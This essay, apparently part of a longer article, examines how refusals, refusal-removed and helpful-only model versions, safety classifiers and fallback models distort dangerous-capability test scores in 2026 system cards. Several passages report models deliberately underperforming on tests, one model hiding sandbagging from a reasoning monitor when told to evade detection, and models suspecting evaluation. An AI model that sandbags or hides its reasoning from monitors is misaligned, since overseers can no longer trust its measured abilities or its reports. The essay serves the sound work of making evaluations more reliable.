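The Qwen models show that an answer can reveal as little about a model's knowledge as a refusal does. Alibaba's models avoid subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, either by refusing or by giving the Party's view. In a reply under their post, the researchers give figures for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and its refusal-removed version when both were allowed to reason first:

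| Version | Refused | Gave the Party's view | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
| Refusal-removed | 0.0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |

The edit removed every refusal, but the model gave slanted answers instead. A tester who looked only at the refusal rate would conclude that the edited model's answers now reflect its knowledge of these subjects, and would blame a low score on a history test on missing knowledge. If fine-tuning then removed the slant, the tester would think it had taught the model history.

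#### How far can better training fix these problems?

To find out where the defects come from, Khursheed and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests. The models developed many of the same defects, including misalignment, regret and excessive agreement with users. As a control, the researchers replaced the examples of compliance with the same amount of harmless data. The control models did not become seriously misaligned, so the examples of compliance seem to be responsible, rather than fine-tuning in general.

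The researchers then tried character training, which teaches a model what kind of assistant it is meant to be instead of only rewarding it for complying. They wrote a description of a helpful-only assistant and trained the models on questions and answers about it. For some versions they added artificial documents based on the description. The results were mixed:

- The models were less misaligned and less likely to express regret, and they still complied with most harmful requests.
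- They were better at following a system prompt that told them to refuse, and the Qwen versions gave fewer censored answers.
- They still often went along with users' delusions, although the training was meant to prevent this.
- The versions trained on the artificial documents deliberately underperformed on arithmetic more often than the other helpful-only models or the ordinary ones. Occasionally they did so without having been given a goal, after making one up in their reasoning.

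The last result matters most for measuring ability, because the versions with the artificial documents were the most likely to hold back on a test. They would have looked like the best baselines to somebody who only talked to them, since they were the most consistent in character and rarely regretted their answers.

A helpful-only model need not have these faults. OpenAI's anti-refusal version of gpt-oss, for example, kept its scores on general tests. But a developer has to show that each model is free of them, since the faults varied so much among the five models that Khursheed and colleagues examined. A commenter on their post who had run similar experiments found that editing a model left its other tendencies mostly intact but didn't remove every refusal, while fine-tuning could achieve full compliance but introduced some misalignment.

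### Checking a baseline before using it

An evaluator can look for most of these problems without access to the model's internals. The harmless tests suggested earlier for comparing the untuned model with its substitute are a good start. They should involve the same kind of work as the real test, since a multiple-choice test can miss damage to long answers or programming, as it could have with Gemma. Counting refusals on these tests also helps, because a model that loses 2 points through damage and gains 2 by refusing less will look unchanged. In Young's study, 41 of the 42 edited models refused fewer harmless requests than their originals.

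Small tests can't detect small losses. If two models each score about 70% on 1,000 questions, the difference between them has a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Comparing the models question by question makes the estimate more precise. Write b for the number of questions that only the original gets right and c for the number that only the substitute gets right:

change = (c − b)/N, with a margin of error of about 2√(b + c)/N

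If the models differ on 100 of the 1,000 questions, the margin is about 2 points. Ruling out a loss of 1 point would require about 4,000 questions at the same rate of disagreement.

Even if removing refusals doesn't change scores on harmless tests, it might affect answers about dangerous subjects in particular. The method that Nikolić and colleagues used for jailbreaks could help test this. An evaluator could teach a copy of the model to refuse questions with known answers, such as chemistry questions, then remove the refusals and see whether the original score returns. Refusals taught through such brief training may be easier to remove without side effects than those from a developer's own safety training, so a recovered score would be encouraging but not conclusive.

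The substitute's refusal rate on the real test has to be measured on the exact copy used as the baseline, because copies edited the same way can differ. When Young repeated the edits on two small models with a different random seed, the share of harmful requests the models refused typically changed by 9 percentage points, and in one case by 25.

Somebody should also read a sample of the answers, along with any reasoning the model produced. A reader can notice vague or slanted answers that a refusal detector would miss, and may find reasoning in favor of doing badly. The size of the sample limits what the reader can rule out. If a problem affects a share p of the responses, the chance that n randomly chosen responses include no examples of it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If 100 randomly chosen transcripts show no sign of a problem, the evaluator can be 95% confident that it affects less than about 3% of the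 responses, provided that the reader would have recognized it.

When a check does find a loss, adding the missing points back to the baseline is unreliable, since the same change can leave a model's accuracy intact on one test and reduce it by a quarter on another. The evaluator also cannot assume that the loss cancels out in the three-version split described earlier, even if both non-refusing versions went through the same removal, because task training may have made one of them better able to withstand it. It is safer to repeat the comparison with a second kind of substitute, such as an edited model alongside a helpful-only one. If the two give similar gains, damage from either method is a less likely explanation, because both would have to be damaged to the same extent.

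## What do developers and outside evaluators do in practice?

Companies usually publish a system card with each new AI model, a document describing how they tested the model and what they found. The 2026 system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI use several of the remedies described so far, sometimes side by side. A score in a system card can therefore come from a version of the model that no customer can use, while a score on a public ranking may depend on safeguards outside the model.

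### Blocks by a separate classifier

Some refusals come from a company's filter instead of the model, as happened on many of the biological research tasks described earlier. Anthropic's filters are classifiers that block requests they classify as dangerous, whether or not the model would have answered.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, but Fable, the widely available version, has stricter safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model answers instead, with Opus 4.8 handling cybersecurity and Opus 5 handling biology.

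With this kind of replacement, called a fallback, a test score mixes the abilities of two models:

score = (1 − b) × a + b × f

Here b is the share of questions the classifier blocks, a is the main model's accuracy on the rest, and f is the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked questions. If there is no fallback and blocked questions count as wrong, the last term is zero.

A change in the classifier can then look like a change in the model. In early testing across its own products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Suppose the share of blocked questions on some test fell by the same proportion, from 20% to 9%, while the main model stayed 80% accurate and the fallback model 50% accurate:

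| How the tester treats blocked questions | Score with 20% blocked | Score with 9% blocked | False gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 64.0% | 72.8% | 8.8 points |
| Score the fallback model's answer | 74.0% | 77.3% | 3.3 points |

The fallback makes the false gain smaller but harder to notice. The older model's answer looks like any other answer, so a refusal detector won't flag it. The tester needs a record of which model wrote each response.

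Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, labels some Claude scores "with fallback", which probably means that they include answers from the replacement model. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Fable 5 got 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge, and that one run cost about $2,200 "including fallback costs", so another model seems to have written some of the answers credited to Fable 5. Such a score fairly describes the service that customers pay for, but it is a less exact measure of the model.

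Anthropic also changes what its classifiers allow. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5* (2026), Opus 5 has the same cybersecurity safeguards as Fable 5, except that it lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic later made the same change in Fable 5.1. A tester who compared how well the public versions of Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 find vulnerabilities in source code might mistake the effect of the looser classifiers for an improvement in the model's ability.

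Developers can avoid this by switching the classifiers off. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published software vulnerabilities. Help Net Security reports scores of 89.6% for Mythos 5.2 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 "with safeguards disabled". Because Opus's safeguards were off, blocked responses can't explain why it scored 8.3 points lower. If Mythos's looser safeguards blocked anything during the test, the true gap is larger.

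### Which versions does Anthropic test?

The scores in the Opus 5 card come from the final model with its safeguards in place, unless Anthropic says otherwise, for instance when it used a helpful-only version. For the earlier Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested the final release candidate and snapshots saved during training, including several with safety training and several helpful-only ones.

Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could plan and run a covert influence campaign, such as one using a network of fake accounts. The fully trained, released model refused, which showed that it wouldn't do the task, but not whether it could. The helpful-only version attempted the task and, according to Anthropic, fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would require.

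Anthropic repeated the test for its next model, and *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a helpful-only variant was more capable than Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The Opus 5 card describes its helpful-only version as having no safeguards, while the Opus 5.5 card describes a variant "with reduced safety training". If the newer variant kept more of its safety training, it might have refused more often, and the comparison would understate the improvement. In 2025, Bowen and colleagues warned about loosely defined labels like these. A refusal count for each version would show whether the newer one refused more.

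Safeguards can also hide a difference between two models. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) reports that without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did somewhat better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on most cybersecurity tests. With safeguards, the two performed about the same. For example, if the older model could solve 50% of a set of tasks and the newer one 60%, but safeguards stopped 10% of the older model's successes and 25% of the newer one's, both would score 45%. The upgrade would make no difference to a customer on these tasks, but the 10-point difference without safeguards would matter to anyone worried about stolen or jailbroken models.

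#### Looking for refusals in the transcripts

Anthropic has also checked whether refusals or deliberate underperformance affected its tests of dangerous abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of that model's system card, quotes the card's description of the method. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 search a random sample of 1,000 test transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy, unhelpfulness, and signs that the tested model had considered any of these. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots, the final one and a helpful-only one.

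Pooling the four snapshots makes the check less informative. If each supplied 250 transcripts and only the helpful-only snapshot refused, 20 times, the overall refusal rate would be 2%, but the rate for the helpful-only snapshot, which matters most for measuring ability, would be 8%. Reporting the results for each snapshot would fix this without extra testing.

The check also depends on whether the grader can recognize deliberate underperformance. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to underperform on purpose without ever revealing it in its visible reasoning. He doubts this will stay true as models improve, and a newer result from OpenAI suggests he is right to worry.

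OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company told two of its models, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. Accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then had a monitor read the models' reasoning on the questions they had answered correctly before the instruction and wrongly after it. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's cases but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

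Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it underperforms on its own initiative. When OpenAI told it only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it didn't hide what it was doing on this test. But the result makes a clean set of transcripts less reassuring. If a grader finds no cases in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate is probably below 0.3% if the grader recognizes every case, but it could be as high as 3% if the grader recognizes only one in ten.

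### How does OpenAI score refusals?

OpenAI's card for Astra gives two scores on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge. One is the ordinary score. For the other, OpenAI uses automated detectors to find refusals and counts them all as correct answers. These are the lower and upper bounds described earlier, C/N and (C + R)/N, provided that every refusal originally earned zero. On that assumption we can also work out the score with refusals dropped:

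| Test | Refusals wrong | Refusals dropped | Refusals correct | Expert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published protocols | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

On three of these tests, the treatment of refusals doesn't affect whether Astra passes the threshold. It does on the tacit knowledge test, which covers things people usually learn by working in a laboratory. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 60 and 16 refusals or incomplete answers. Astra would reach the threshold if it could answer 10 of those 16 correctly. If it could only guess among the four options, it would get about 4 more right and score 70%, well below the experts.

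OpenAI uses the upper score, which suits a decision about whether to apply strong safeguards, because overestimating a dangerous ability is safer than underestimating it. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, including the one for this test. OpenAI treats it as having "High" capability in biology, meaning it might give meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat.

The upper score is a poor measure of improvement because a model can raise it by refusing more. For example, a model might answer all 60 questions and get 42 right, or 70%. A later version has the same knowledge but refuses 16 questions, 10 of which it would have got right. Its ordinary score falls to 53%, but its upper score, which counts refusals as correct, rises to 80%. Either change could be mistaken for a change in knowledge.

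Something like this seems to have happened with Astra. It refused noticeably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI says the largest jumps in its reported scores come mostly from safety training rather than greater ability.

#### Switching to a helpful-only version

For more advanced abilities, OpenAI's "Critical" level, many of the relevant tasks are ones it has trained its models to refuse. Here it also tests a helpful-only version and uses the better of the two results. Three of the tests ask a model to predict the outcome of real but unpublished experiments:

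| What the model predicts | Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations affect a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Whether coronaviruses can enter cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria evolves (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the third. Refusals therefore probably had little effect on these scores, and testing only that version would have lowered one of them. Taking the better result is a sensible precaution when neither version is reliably stronger.

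The helpful-only version can also help show whether refusals caused a low score. On an older test of predicting which of five designed proteins will bind to a target, Astra scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. The helpful-only version also scored 0.0%, so refusals are probably not the cause, unless that version refused too. OpenAI is retiring the test, in part because some unfinished versions of the model worked out from a variable's name that only one protein was correct.

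#### Tests by an outside group

SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested gpt-oss, examined several versions of Astra for OpenAI, including a helpful-only version and two with safeguards. It ran its capability tests with OpenAI's classifiers turned off. For knowledge tests, it used a version that could still refuse and excluded the refused questions from the score.

OpenAI's virology questions come from SecureBio and appear to be those in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. If so, the card contains three scores for Astra on one test: 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong, 57.8% from SecureBio with refusals dropped, and 63.1% with refusals counted as correct. SecureBio used a pre-release version, which may explain why its figure is lower than the 60.2% that OpenAI's results imply when refusals are dropped. The spread of about 7 points is large enough to reverse many comparisons between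 models, so anyone comparing Astra with another model needs to know how refusals were counted in the other model's score.

#### Fine-tuning as a test for AI agents

OpenAI also compares fine-tuned models with untuned ones when it tests whether its models could speed up AI research. In PostTrainBench Lite, an AI agent gets an open base model, one processor and five hours to improve the base model's score on a given benchmark. OpenAI scores the agent with a formula much like the performance gap recovered:

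reward = (score after the agent's training − base model's score) / (chat model's score − base model's score)

OpenAI limits the result to between 0 and 1, and the chat model is the developer's own instruction-tuned version. Since the baseline is a base model, an agent can earn credit by teaching it to put answers in the format the scoring program requires. Suppose a base model can solve 40% of a set of math problems but scores 20% because half of its correct answers are in the wrong format, while the chat model scores 80%. An agent that fixes only the format raises the score to 40% and earns a reward of 0.33 without improving the model's math ability.

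This isn't a flaw if the aim is to test whether an agent can do a model trainer's job, since fixing the format is part of that job. But a reward of 0.33 isn't evidence that the agent taught the base model a third of what it was missing.

### Can a test show that a model lacks an ability?

OpenAI describes its capability scores as a lower bound, because better prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs might raise them. A lower bound is enough to show that a model has an ability. Astra beats the expert threshold on virology questions without any adjustment, so further attempts to raise its score could only strengthen the conclusion that it can perform at that level.

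The reasoning is weaker when a developer uses a low score to rule out an ability. OpenAI concludes that Astra doesn't need to be treated as Critical in biology because it scored below every threshold, but those scores are lower bounds, so its true ability could still be above them. Testing a helpful-only version removes one reason for a low score, but the developer also has to argue that the remaining reasons are unlikely or too small to matter. Astra's scores on the prediction tests were far below the thresholds, which supports that argument.

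Redwood Research gives three reasons a helpful-only model may perform below its maximum ability: it may still be averse to harm, it may imitate human methods, or it may underperform deliberately. Prompting supports a claim about maximum ability only when the developer has grounds to rule out all three. Otherwise, how much more the developer has to do depends on which reasons remain.

A developer can check whether a helpful-only model is still averse to dangerous requests by testing it on ones that weren't part of its training. Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. To justify relying on prompting alone, a developer also needs evidence that the model doesn't underperform selectively on the few tests that matter most.

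That evidence is becoming harder to get. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. After its own experiments, OpenAI says it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Both findings weaken any argument that relies on a model's visible reasoning to show that it was trying, though neither shows that a model has cheated on a test of dangerous abilities.

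Fine-tuning on the task is then the stronger method. It rewards the model for doing well on the kind of work it might otherwise do badly on purpose, and if the reward depends on results, the model doesn't have to copy a human method. The model may learn the skill from this training, so it can't serve as a baseline. But when the goal is to limit a risk, learning the skill only makes the estimate too high. An evaluator may therefore need two versions of the same model, one without task training as the baseline and one with it to show how dangerous the model could become.

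Even fine-tuning can fail if there are too few good examples or no reliable way to reward success. Many of the most worrying biological tasks have this problem, since nobody can safely check the answers in a laboratory.

### Results before and after safety measures

Bowen and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies should publish test results from both before and after they apply safety measures, because either set can mislead on its own. The earlier results show what could happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the model, but they make a well-protected product look dangerous, while the later results describe the product but can make a very capable model look harmless. They reviewed leading companies' disclosures and found that few companies tested both versions, that methods differed, and that many published results were too vague for policymakers to use.

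The 2026 cards do better on the first point for some tests. Anthropic gave both kinds of result for Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity and for Opus 5 on influence campaigns. OpenAI did so for several of its advanced biology tests. But both companies choose the version test by test, so a reader can't assume two scores in the same card are the same kind of result.

A simple division into before and after also leaves out a stage, now that refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier are separate:

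| Version tested | What can lower the score | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, classifiers off | Lack of ability, and any remaining refusals | What the model can do |
| Released model, classifiers off | The above, and the model's trained refusals | What somebody could get after bypassing the classifiers |
| Released model, classifiers on | All of these, and blocks | What ordinary users get |

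The drop from one row to the next shows how much each layer contributes. OpenAI runs its tests of harmful requests and jailbreaks on the middle version to see how the model behaves without the classifiers. Anthropic also ran some of its tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent without the production safeguards, and the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. That result alone would give a poor picture of the product's safety.

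Comparisons become unclear when a company specifies which version it tested for only one of the models. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorized target in 48% of cases on a new test, while Astra did so in 0%. OpenAI doesn't specify in that sentence whether Astra had production safeguards. If it did, they could account for some of the improvement.

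#### Are the published results too thin?

Some critics question how companies draw conclusions from scores. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon. But he objects that Anthropic doesn't make clear what results would have changed its mind. Without knowing that threshold, an outsider can't tell whether an extra 5 or 10 points from refusals would have mattered.

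OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds, so readers can check how close a result came to them. It acknowledges that the thresholds for its new prediction tests are difficult to set. These are based partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, so a score just below one of them is not reassuring.

Outside testers don't always examine the released model either. Mowshowitz notes that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, which was stronger at AI research than the version Anthropic released. Testing the early version is a reasonable way to estimate the most the model could do, but its score can't serve as a baseline for the released model.

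Limited time and access also affect the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined how easily people could monitor Astra's reasoning, but didn't have time to finish testing Astra as an agent. On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing. Without those summaries, an evaluator has less evidence of whether a failed attempt was a refusal, a lack of ability or a lack of effort.

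Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards, because the full version could help attackers. It doesn't publish the scenarios it uses to study biological threats, though it has shown them to selected outside experts. It also leaves out the names of products in which Astra found flaws that may still be unpatched. As a compromise, Bowen and colleagues suggested requiring companies to give approved government bodies their results from before and after safety measures, with a lower minimum standard for what they tell the public.

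These reasons don't apply to most of what a reader needs to judge the effect of refusals. Publishing the number of questions a model refused doesn't reveal the questions. A detailed breakdown of what a classifier misses could help an attacker, but a total for each test would reveal very little.

### The minimum a report should state

A reader can judge whether refusals distorted a comparison if the report gives the following for every model in it:

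- the exact version, including whether it was a helpful-only model or an early snapshot, and how often that version refused on the test itself
- whether any classifier was running, how many requests it blocked, and whether another model answered them
- the number of right answers, wrong answers, refusals, blocks and other non-answers, for each type of question
- how the testers detected refusals and how they scored them
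- the prompts, tools and number of attempts, and whether the testers fine-tuned the model for the task
- the result that would have changed the conclusion, chosen before the test

The counts take little space to report. For Astra on the tacit knowledge test, they would be 38 right, 6 wrong and 16 refused or not fully answered.
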